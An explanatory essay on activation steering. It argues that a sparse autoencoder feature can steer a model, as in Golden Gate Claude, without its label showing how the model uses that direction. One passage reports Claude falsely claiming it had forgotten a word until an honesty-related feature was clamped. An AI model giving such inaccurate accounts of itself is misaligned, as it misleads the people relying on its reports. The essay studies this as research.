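# Steering that works although the feature label is wrong

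## What a feature label claims and how steering tests it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. A researcher picks a direction in the space of the model's internal states, pushes the state along it, and looks at how the text changes. Many of these directions have a label, a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", which a person or another language model wrote after looking at texts associated with the direction. If pushing along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction makes the model write about the bridge, the label may well be correct, but this result doesn't prove it. A push can make a model write about a concept even when the model does not use that direction to represent the concept, so each label needs its own test.

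### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later work has adopted. It calls the vector that each token carries through the layers the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Some layers also move information between tokens, so the vector for "bridge" can reflect the words "Golden Gate" before it.

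The activation h is the vector a model holds for a token at a given layer. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The individual numbers mean little by themselves because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning unit vectors in activation space. They hypothesize that models represent concepts as directions, and that models fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

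### Sparse autoencoders and where labels come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. The smallest had about 1 million units and the largest about 34 million. Each unit is a feature, and each feature has two parts. Its encoder decides when it fires, and how strongly:

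aᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Its decoder adds the direction dᵢ in that amount, so the rebuilt activation is

ĥ = b₀ + a₁(h)d₁ + a₂(h)d₂ + …

Training sets the weights wᵢ, the offsets bᵢ and b₀, and the directions dᵢ, which here have length one. The number aᵢ(h) is the feature's activation. Over a large body of text, training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁(h) + a₂(h) + …)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises firing, which drives most features to zero on most tokens. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features fired per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error.

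This objective includes no term for concepts, and it doesn't force a feature's encoder weights wᵢ to match its decoder direction dᵢ. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of toy models whose true features are known in advance, points out that a decoder direction can align exactly with a true feature even though the encoder never fires when that feature is present.

Feature labels are based on the text that makes the encoder activate a feature. Templeton and colleagues ran public text through the model, collected the 20 passages on which a feature fired most strongly, and looked for what they had in common. No person could read the passages for millions of features, so a language model writes a description from some passages and then predicts where the feature will fire on others. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) observe in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers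 usually choose features for steering in the same way, by looking at the texts that activate them.

A label that fits the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly may fit the rest badly. Templeton and colleagues had a model grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well roughly 1,000 activating passages per feature matched the label. Passages with strong activations matched closely, and those with weak activations less so. The bridge feature, for instance, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to measure whether a feature fires on all the text its label covers, because nobody has an unbiased sample of such text.

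*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a label as a hypothesis. It counts a handful of selected passages as weak support, correct predictions on unseen passages as moderate support, and success on deliberately chosen near misses as stronger support. Prediction scores still need careful interpretation, because automatic labelling can score well on random structure, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) notes.

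### Adding and clamping

Steering by addition replaces the activation h with

h + αd

where d is a direction and α, the steering strength, sets how far the push goes. The push is the same at every token to which the researcher applies it. No sparse autoencoder is necessary. In the common recipe, which Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, followed with 50 pairs of prompts per trait, the two prompts in a pair differ in one trait, such as politeness. The researcher averages the activations on each side, subtracts one average from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to h.

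Clamping fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value c. Templeton and colleagues split h into the reconstruction ĥ and the error e, put c in place of aᵢ(h) in the sum, add e back unchanged, and let the later layers run on the result. They do this at every token. Written out, all the other terms cancel and h becomes

h + (c − aᵢ(h))dᵢ

Clamping is therefore also a push along dᵢ, but its length depends on what the encoder computes at that token. For example, if a researcher clamps a feature at 10, the push has length 10 where the feature is inactive and length 3 where its activation is already 7. Where the activation is 12, the push has length 2 in the opposite direction. Adding 10dᵢ would move all three tokens by 10. Clamping at zero is a form of ablation that removes what the encoder detected and leaves tokens where the feature was inactive unchanged.

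The measured effect of steering also depends on whether the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, is kept. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that running the model on the edited reconstruction alone mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of losing that part. Arad and colleagues use a procedure of this sort. They raise the feature's activation by a multiple of the strongest activation that any feature has on the input, and pass on the decoder's output without the error term. The same nominal steering strength can therefore correspond to quite different interventions in two studies.

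Many steering demonstrations begin with a prompt unrelated to the concept, so the feature is inactive and clamping it at c is the same as adding cdᵢ. The label describes the encoder's behaviour, but the encoder does not affect the vector added in this case. The model's output depends on the direction dᵢ and on how later layers process it.

### Three claims in one label

A researcher who labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" may be making any or all of these claims:

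1. Detection: the feature fires when the bridge is present in the text, and stays silent when it is not.
2. Steering: pushing the activation along the feature's direction makes the model write about the bridge.
3. Use: the model relies on that direction when it processes ordinary text about the bridge.

Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the same distinction for sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, be useful for steering it, or represent the model's own judgement of it, and each possibility needs a different test.

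In practice, the text that activates a feature can differ from the text that steering it produces. In Google's Gemma 2 model, Arad and colleagues found an early-layer feature that fires on forms of the word "primary". Steering it gently did nothing, and steering it hard made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Steering a later-layer feature at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, but none of the tokens on which the feature fired most strongly were among the hair words that its direction makes more likely. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives the general reason. A score computed from observed activations can rank features, but the effect of an edit also depends on how sensitive the output is to a change in the activation, which observed activations alone do not show.

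Knowing what a feature detects also tells us little about whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues concede that a feature could respond reliably to something and have no function. On two example prompts, they compared how strongly each feature fired with how much the output changed when they ablated it, and the correlation was only about 0.12. Ablation effects correlated much better, at about 0.81, with attribution, which estimates each feature's contribution using the output's sensitivity to that feature. The gap is large, though two prompts are a small sample.

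A steering experiment directly tests the claim about what steering will do. Researchers often go further and treat successful steering as evidence of how the model uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues called their steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations "line up with how they are used by the model". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) opens by noting that steering can control honesty, harmlessness and refusal, and takes this to suggest that the model encodes such properties roughly along single directions. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), the experimenters made a model describe a red rose as blue by removing one colour's vector and adding another's. They took their success across natural images as a sign that the vectors match the model's internal template for colour. Jørgensen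 and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, likewise hold that successful steering would confirm the "ground truth" label of a feature.

Templeton and colleagues wrote their labels using only texts on which the features fired, then steered the features on texts where they were silent. The labels correctly predicted the effects, and they could have been wrong. This is good evidence that the direction has some connection with the concept. It is weaker evidence about use, because steering tests how later layers respond to an unusually large amount of dᵢ, while the use claim concerns the amounts found in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required clamping a feature outside the range they had observed in the SAE's training data. They suspect this is because they moved one feature at a time, whereas several related features fire together in ordinary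 text. If so, the large push stands in for a normal group of features. That explanation is plausible, but the steering results cannot confirm it.

Joshi and colleagues frame the objection using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates questions about what occurs together, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one. A label that predicts firing is evidence of association, while steering is evidence about an intervention and identifies a "control handle". Saying that the model represents the concept means that the direction carries the concept within the model's own computation. Steering does not establish this because the direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, or the push may exploit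 a shortcut that the model does not normally take. Venkatesh and Kurapath reject the same inference because input and output behaviour does not single out one steering direction.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings, which seems fair, since words such as "encodes" and "represents" can easily be used to make different claims.

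### How a label can be wrong

A feature label can be wrong in several ways. In each of the hypothetical cases below, steering the feature could still produce text that fits the label.

- The label is too broad. A feature labelled "bridges" fires on suspension bridges and is silent on stone arches. Pushing it yields suspension bridges, which any judge would accept as bridges.
- The label is too narrow. A feature labelled "violins" fires on all string instruments, but its 20 strongest passages happened to come from violin reviews. Pushing it often yields violins, and the occasional cello looks like noise.
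- The label is true of outputs but not of inputs. Pushing a feature labelled "apologies" makes the model apologise. In ordinary text the feature fires on missed deadlines and broken vases, where an apology is likely to come next.
- The label names a correlated concept. A feature labelled "winter" responds to snow. It fires on a glacier in July and is silent on a mild January in Lisbon, yet pushing it produces winter scenes, because snow and winter go together in text.
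- The label names something the direction does not represent at all. A feature fires on the page footers of one travel website, several of which mention lighthouses, and so gets the label "lighthouses". A strong push along its direction happens to raise the probability of lighthouse words, while the model handles ordinary passages about lighthouses without it.

When a label is too broad or too narrow, one of two rates tends to be high and the other low. Jørgensen and Hansen use these rates to match features with labels. Precision is the share of the feature's firings where the label applies, and recall is the share of the label's cases where the feature fires. The "bridges" feature has high precision and low recall, and the "violins" feature the reverse. Low recall can also result from feature absorption and feature splitting, which affect how an SAE spreads concepts across features. A label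 that names a correlated concept is harder to catch, because both rates can be high until the correlation breaks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a feature that relies on the correlation between gender and profession. Steering with it may fail on texts where that correlation no longer holds.

The lighthouse case calls for a term that does not prejudge the matter. A topic lever is a direction that raises the chance of text about a topic when pushed, whether or not the model uses the direction to represent that topic. In symbols, d is a topic lever for topic T if

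P(text about T, given h + αd) > P(text about T, given h)

for some range of steering strengths α, on average over a stated set of prompts. The definition covers the steering claim and leaves detection and use open. A direction that the model does use to represent lighthouses can be a topic lever for lighthouses, and so can the accidental one from the travel website. Calling a direction a topic lever is therefore no verdict against its label. The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet counts as one on the strength of its steering results, and whether it is also the model's own representation of the bridge is a question for other evidence.

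## Golden Gate Claude and what its steering showed

Most of the evidence about the bridge feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* and from a 24-hour public demonstration that Anthropic ran in the same week of May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The bridge feature, which the paper calls 34M/31164353, is in the largest. About 65% of the features in that SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million that did. The SAEs' training data was all text and included none of the question-and-answer dialogues in which people normally use Claude.

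### What makes the bridge feature fire

The passages printed by Templeton and colleagues that activate the feature most strongly all name the Golden Gate Bridge. One is about a park next to it, another about getting there before sunset. Claude 3 Opus, also from Anthropic, graded the larger sample of passages from 0 to 3 for how well the label fit. A 0 means that the label is unrelated to the passage, and a 1 that it is only vaguely related or relates to another part of the passage. A 2 means that it fits the marked words loosely or fits the text near them, and a 3 that it cleanly identifies them. The researchers checked some of the scores by hand.

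The feature's weaker activations, which matched the label less well, occur on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model may use weak activations to represent low confidence, that the feature may respond fully to central cases and partly to related ones, or that the SAE may have separated neighbouring concepts badly. They also allow that a label may be slightly wrong about what a feature does, and that the error would show up mainly at low activations. A feature for "San Francisco landmarks, above all the bridge" would produce much the same pattern of scores.

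The rubric covers only text on which the feature fires, so it measures precision. The researchers tested recall, which the paper calls sensitivity, on a much smaller scale. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language. It also fires on pictures. Some features fire on almost any image, so for one image of the bridge, the researchers excluded features that also fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge feature ranked first among the rest.

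These checks make it hard to argue that the feature follows a particular string of English letters. They are easy cases, though, because the first sentence of an encyclopedia article names its subject. Passages that describe the bridge without naming it would be a harder test of recall, and passages about Golden Gate Park or the strait under the bridge would be a harder test of precision.

The bridge feature also has company. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next four strongest features fire on the following:

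- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sites, have decoder directions close to the bridge feature's, and a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE splits into eleven in the largest. The firing evidence supports the label well as a description of what activates the feature, but it doesn't show how much of the model's processing of the bridge uses this one direction.

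### The clamp and the public demo

Templeton and colleagues give clamping values as multiples of a feature's strongest observed activation over the SAE's training data. They typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. The value that produced interesting behaviour varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum, the model usually broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

Anthropic researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation. When asked "what is your physical form?", Claude usually answers that it has none, but with the feature clamped it identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

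Anthropic then opened a clamped model to the public as Golden Gate Claude. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story. Anthropic stressed that it had neither retrained the model nor given it hidden instructions to act like a bridge, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". In *Golden Gate Claude*, a blog post from the day of the demo, Willison described asking for names for a pet pelican and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

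The model did not always claim to be the bridge. riceissa (2024), in *golden gate claude, round 1*, recorded it answering "who are you?" by saying that it was Claude, an AI created by Anthropic, with a particular fascination for the bridge. Anthropic's announcement gives no clamping value for the demo, so the difference from the paper's example could come from the clamping strength, the wording of the question or chance. The model also sometimes detected that its answers had gone wrong. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* quotes it breaking off to start again, then writing that it could not picture making an apple pie without the bridge. Evidently the model was still processing the request for a pie while the bridge kept entering the answer.

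For each feature they present, Templeton and colleagues set out to establish that the concept is reliably present when the feature fires and that changing the feature's activation produces relevant behaviour. These correspond to the precision half of the detection claim and to the steering claim. They did not set out to establish use, but they make a claim about it when they call their steering results compelling evidence. Anthropic went further on the demo page, writing that finding and altering such features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

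Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers are more cautious. They acknowledge in the abstract that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether features faithfully capture the model's computations. They also list ways they might be misled, including cases where a feature's downstream effects differ from what its activations suggest. They had seen no evidence of this at the time, though later studies did find off-target effects.

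Another problem is how the examples were selected. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, pointed out that Templeton and colleagues' list of limitations omits this, so readers cannot tell how typical the examples are. The objection is fair for steering. Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge feature and three others because their meanings were straightforward, and they say these are not a representative sample. They did test randomly chosen features, but only on how well a description matched or predicted the text that activated them.

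### A transit feature that also produces a bridge

Feature 1M/3, from the smallest SAE, fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Templeton and colleagues label it "transit infrastructure". When they clamped it at 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They consider this consistent with the transit label, just as they consider the result of the other clamp consistent with the bridge label.

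Suppose that someone knows only that a clamp made a model write about a bridge. How far this should move them towards one label and away from the other depends on a ratio:

P(bridge text | the label is "Golden Gate Bridge") / P(bridge text | the label is "transit infrastructure")

Bridge text is strong evidence for the first label if the ratio is large, but almost no evidence for either label if the ratio is close to 1. One example is too few to estimate the lower probability, but it shows that a feature with the transit label can produce bridge text, so bridge text alone is not enough to determine which label is right.

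The full outputs give more evidence about the feature's label than the fact that a bridge appeared. Golden Gate Claude named the Golden Gate Bridge specifically, even in answers about money, love and pelicans. A transit feature should sometimes produce a ferry or a tunnel. Someone who recorded which bridge appeared, and how often something else did, could reject the label "transit infrastructure" with some confidence.

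Alternative labels close in meaning to "the Golden Gate Bridge" are harder to reject. Amplifying a feature for phrases containing "Golden Gate", or one for San Francisco landmarks, could easily make the model talk about the bridge. So might amplifying the paper's feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions, which fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. To separate these labels by steering, an experimenter would have to clamp the neighbouring features too, at comparable strengths, and check whether 34M/31164353 makes the model talk about the bridge more reliably than they do.

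In another case from the paper, features with different labels led to the same behaviour. When the researchers told Claude to forget a word, it claimed that it had, although a model of this kind cannot do so. They then clamped a feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" at twice its maximum just before the final answer, and the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. If the researchers had tried only the honesty feature, the result would have seemed to confirm its label.

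An appendix to the paper compares features with directions built from only one or two texts that show a concept. The researchers took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked, and for each they built a direction in the usual way, by subtracting average activations. In five cases the direction failed to steer the model usefully. In the other two, gender bias and agreement, it worked about as well as the feature. The researchers also looked at the texts that scored highest along directions built this way, and they could not interpret any of the directions. A direction can therefore steer a model towards a concept even when its highest-scoring texts do not reveal that concept. The comparison was informal, with steering strengths tuned by hand, and it favoured features because it included only cases where they had already worked.

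### Addition and code errors

Some of the paper's other steering experiments test the label harder. Feature 1M/697189 fires on functions that add numbers. It fires on the name "bar" if the code defines the function bar as x + y, but not if the code defines it as x * y. The same holds for indirect definitions. In one pair of examples, the code defines one function that adds and another that multiplies, and then defines bar by calling one of the two. The feature fires only when bar calls the function that adds. Both versions contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so the presence of a symbol cannot explain the difference.

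Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature at 5 times its maximum while Claude read code that contained no addition. The prompt defined foo as x * y and asked for the output of foo(1, 2). Claude normally answers 2, but with the feature clamped it answered 3 and explained that foo returns the sum of its arguments.

This is better evidence for a label than a mention of a bridge, because the label "addition" predicts a specific answer. The number 3 is not in the prompt, and it is no more associated with addition than any other number. A direction that merely made the model write about addition might produce words such as "plus" and "sum", but it would not determine the result. Labels such as "arithmetic" or "Python functions" do not predict 3 either. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore much larger for these rivals than for the bridge and transit labels.

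At least one other explanation remains possible. After 1 and 2, the number 3 also comes next in counting, and a model that has written 3 may then explain it as a sum. Running the test with 17 and 26, where addition predicts 43, would distinguish addition from counting.

The researchers also measured the feature's contribution without steering. When a prompt asks the model to run code that includes an addition function, the feature ranks among the ten with the strongest attributions. Attribution is an approximation, but it uses the feature's actual activation on that prompt. Unlike clamping the feature far above its normal range, it therefore provides evidence about how the model normally uses the feature.

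Feature 1M/1013764, labelled "code error", has a similar mix of evidence. It fires on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about directions. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid arguments, so "typos in code" would be too narrow a label. The researchers steered it both ways:

- At 3 times its maximum, on correct code that adds 1 and 2, the model invented an error message.
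- At −5 times its maximum, on code with the misspelled variable, the model ignored the bug and gave 3, the output of the corrected program.
- At the same negative value, with an extra Python prompt symbol at the end of the text, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

A different label, "an error message comes next", would explain the first two results. Increasing the feature's activation would produce an error message, and decreasing it would suppress the message, leaving the ordinary output as the most likely continuation. That label would describe the feature's outputs correctly but not its inputs. The rewritten function is harder to explain with this label, because the model had to find the bug and fix it. Templeton and colleagues think this result suggests a deep connection to the model's understanding of bugs, but they warn that the behaviour depends on the details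 of the prompt.

In another example, with a feature for unsafe code set to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a string and never freed the memory. Normally it reserves enough memory and frees it. The steering produced a particular vulnerability in otherwise ordinary code, whereas only raising the subject of security might have produced a paragraph about vulnerabilities.

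### The Eiffel Tower version

Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet because the model is proprietary. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried the same kind of demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open 32-layer model, using SAEs that others had published. Louapre searched Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and found 19 whose most strongly activating texts were clearly about the Eiffel Tower. Louapre discarded features that seemed to be about Paris, towers or landmarks in general, and those that fired on fragments such as "iff". Only feature 21576 was left in layer 15, near the middle of the model. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

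The catalogue also lists the tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises most. They include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and none has an obvious link to the tower. The increases are tiny, about 0.07. If the direction does not favour tower words by itself, the later layers must be mostly responsible for turning the push into text about the tower. In a preliminary result that supports this, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

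A workable strength was hard to find. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", adding the direction at a strength of 8 made the model say it was a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 made the model mention the tower. Louapre then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often but its answers got worse, and at higher strengths it wrote strings such as "E E E E". The best compromise was 8.5, a little more than half the typical length of an activation at that layer.

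Louapre tested this strength on 400 instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steered model averaged 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78. Louapre combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any of them is zero. The steered model scored 0.44 on this measure, while an unsteered model given a written instruction to mention the tower in every response scored 1.67.

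Clamping produced more mentions of the tower than adding did, with no loss on the other scores, and a penalty on repeated words made the text more fluent. Louapre suggests that clamping may counteract features that suppress the tower when steering drives it too high, but did not test this. Steering two or eight tower features was only marginally better than steering one. The features may be redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination of strengths.

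Louapre could not explain why such high clamping values worked on Claude. Five to ten times the maximum would be about 25 to 50 for the Llama feature, and anything above 20 almost always led to gibberish. The size of each feature's maximum relative to the model's activations may partly explain the difference. The Llama feature's maximum is about a third of the typical activation length at its layer, so ten times the maximum is more than three times that length. If the bridge feature's maximum is a much smaller share of Claude's activation length, the same multiple would be a much smaller relative change. Templeton and colleagues do not report that share, which would settle the question.

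The study supports the steering claim in a second model, for a feature that Louapre chose by its input texts. But Louapre excluded features for Paris, towers and landmarks, so the experiment has no test comparable to the transit clamp. A Paris feature might have brought up the Eiffel Tower just as often.

### Which claims the evidence supports

| Observation | Detection | Steering | Use by the model |
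|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge feature: scored activations, several languages, images | Good on precision, limited on recall | None | None |
| Bridge feature clamped at 10 times its maximum, and the demo | None | Strong | Weak |
| Transit feature clamped at 5 times its maximum | None | One example | Weak, and bridge text fits both labels |
| Addition feature: paired code examples, attribution, 3 instead of 2 | Good | Strong for one prompt | Moderate |
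| Code error feature: tests on several kinds of bug, clamped up and down | Good | Strong for a few prompts | Moderate |
| Eiffel Tower feature: strongest texts, 400 steered answers | Some | Moderate, within a narrow range of strengths | Weak |

The case for the bridge label rests mainly on which inputs activate the feature, and that evidence could persuade a reader who had never seen the model call itself a bridge. Clamping the feature also showed that its direction has some connection with text about the bridge. That was already likely because the feature fires so consistently on the bridge, whether the model relies on the direction or the direction merely accompanies whatever the model does rely on. Golden Gate Claude is famous because its answers were strange and entertaining, which has little to do with how well they distinguish one label from another.

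Other parts of the paper give evidence that the model uses particular features. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated the active features one at a time. The features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" included those for Bryant, California, capitals and Los Angeles. When the sentence asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, ablating the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the model uses them to work out where Bryant played. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. Still, it tests features at the strengths they have in ordinary text, whereas the published case for the bridge feature rests on steering and on the inputs that activate the feature.

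## How a push along one direction becomes text about a topic

Clamping the bridge feature changed the activations at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the rest of the model ran as usual. The later layers and the output step turned that change into words about bridges, and those words then influenced the text that followed.

### From the pushed activation to the next word

Suppose that a researcher adds αd to the activation h at a middle layer. The vector that arrives at the end of the model is then

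h + αd + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add when they run on the pushed activation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, break down the steered model in this way. The model rescales the final vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and compares the result with a stored vector u for each word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, these are tokens.) The score of a word w is

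s(w) = u(w) · N(h + αd + R(α))

where N stands for the normalisation. The probability of w is exp(s(w)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all words, so only differences between scores matter. A push that raised every score by 5 would change nothing. The model then picks a word at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

The push changes the scores both directly and indirectly. Directly, αd carries through to the output and raises the scores of words whose stored vectors point the same way. Indirectly, it changes the input to the later layers, so their contribution R(α) differs from R(0).

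In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) separated the two routes by training steering vectors to make models solve more math problems, with one vector at one layer per run. A vector added after the last layer can affect the output only by the direct route. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this vector mostly raised the probability that an answer began with "To". A vector added one layer earlier improved accuracy more. When it bypassed the final layer, its effect shrank to about that of the vector added after the last layer. When it bypassed only attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens, more than half of the gain remained. Much of the gain therefore came from the MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

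Vectors added at still earlier layers changed a great deal as they passed through the model. When they reached a later layer, they were nearly perpendicular to the vector the researchers had trained for that layer. Yet the vectors from all layers but the last produced similar shifts at the end of the model, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them. The shift from the last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. These vectors improve reasoning and don't introduce topics, but the result gives reason to expect that a push in the middle of a model will look quite different by the time it reaches the output.

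In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) also found an important indirect route, through the MLPs and the content that attention copies between tokens. Changes in which tokens attend to which mattered little. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature probably depends on the indirect route too, since its direction does not favour tower words by itself.

Looking at only one stage of the indirect route can be misleading. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the SAE features most strongly associated with a trained vector were for function words and punctuation, but the vector's effect on the output scores included a push towards "YES". The paper therefore multiplies how much each feature responds to the vector by how much the output depends on that feature. A feature matters for steering only if both quantities are large.

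### The gradient condition

Calculus combines the two routes in a single number. Let L(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the model writes about the topic, for instance that its next word comes from a list of bridge words. The gradient g of L at h points in the direction in which this log-probability rises fastest, and its length gives the rate. For a small push,

L(h + αd) ≈ L(h) + α(g · d)

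Because d has length one, g · d is the length of g times the cosine of the angle between g and d. Pushing along any direction with a positive product raises the topic's probability, at least for small α. The gradient covers both routes because computing it means working backwards from the scores through the normalisation and all the later layers. If the researcher pushes every token, g is the sum of the gradients at the individual tokens.

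Suppose the gradient has length 0.5, the steering strength is 40, and the cosine between the gradient and the steering direction is 0.1. The topic's log-probability then rises by 0.5 × 40 × 0.1 = 2 nats (natural-log units). This multiplies its probability by e², or about 7.4, and its odds by about the same factor if the topic is rare. A topic that came up once in 1,000 answers would come up about seven times. The steering direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, at an angle of about 84 degrees, and only 1% of its squared length lies along the gradient.

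Pushing along a random direction has a much smaller effect. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The same push changes the log-probability by about 0.3 nats, which multiplies or divides the probability by roughly 1.4. So half of all directions meet the condition for a given topic, but most only weakly.

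The condition depends on what the later layers do with d. The earlier layers matter only because they produce h, the point at which g is computed, and they need not ever write the concept along d. Let m be the average activation on texts about lighthouses minus the average on other texts. If m · d is zero, both kinds of text have the same average amount of d in their activations. If g · d is positive, pushing along d still makes lighthouse text more likely. Both can be true of the same direction, and if someone named that direction "lighthouses" because of its effect, the label would be wrong even though the steering works.

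Experiments with steering vectors of equal length suggest that sometimes several directions work, not only the intended one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.544, three structured comparison vectors scored slightly higher, at 0.612 to 0.665, and a random vector scored 0.175. The vector's length therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, but in the Qwen model the intended vector's success was poor evidence that its direction was the only one that mattered.

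The same approximation explains side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, applies it to features at a later layer, where each feature changes by about α times the dot product of d and that feature's gradient. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will disturb many features. Duan uses the formula only to motivate predictors, then tests them on 300 features in each of four models. Statistics computed before steering predicted how consistent a feature's effects were and how far they spread, although the most useful statistic varied from model to model.

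### Predicting which concepts can be steered

Some concepts respond to steering much more than others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes two measures that can be computed in advance. The first, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is the top-scoring word when the output step is applied directly to the activation at a given layer, skipping all the remaining layers. If the activation for "Paris is the capital of" already gives "France" at layer 22, that prompt counts as a success at that layer. The second, nonlinear measure first passes the activation through a small trained network. When it is high and linear accessibility is low, the activation contains the information, but not in a form that the output step can read directly.

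Billa tested the linear measure on 24 families of prompts. Each family had two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", and used the same few templates throughout. Billa steered along the difference between the average activations for the two answers and measured the rise in the target answer's probability. For continents in Gemma 2 2B, linear accessibility peaked at 0.41, and steering raised the probability by up to 0.20. For "ancient" and "modern", both numbers were zero. Across the families, the rank correlation between peak accessibility and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

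Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score zero on both measures. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these figures is based on only 9 to 14 families. In an earlier comparison of families with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18. Linear accessibility therefore seems useful for identifying concepts that will not respond to this kind of steering, but less reliable for ranking the rest.

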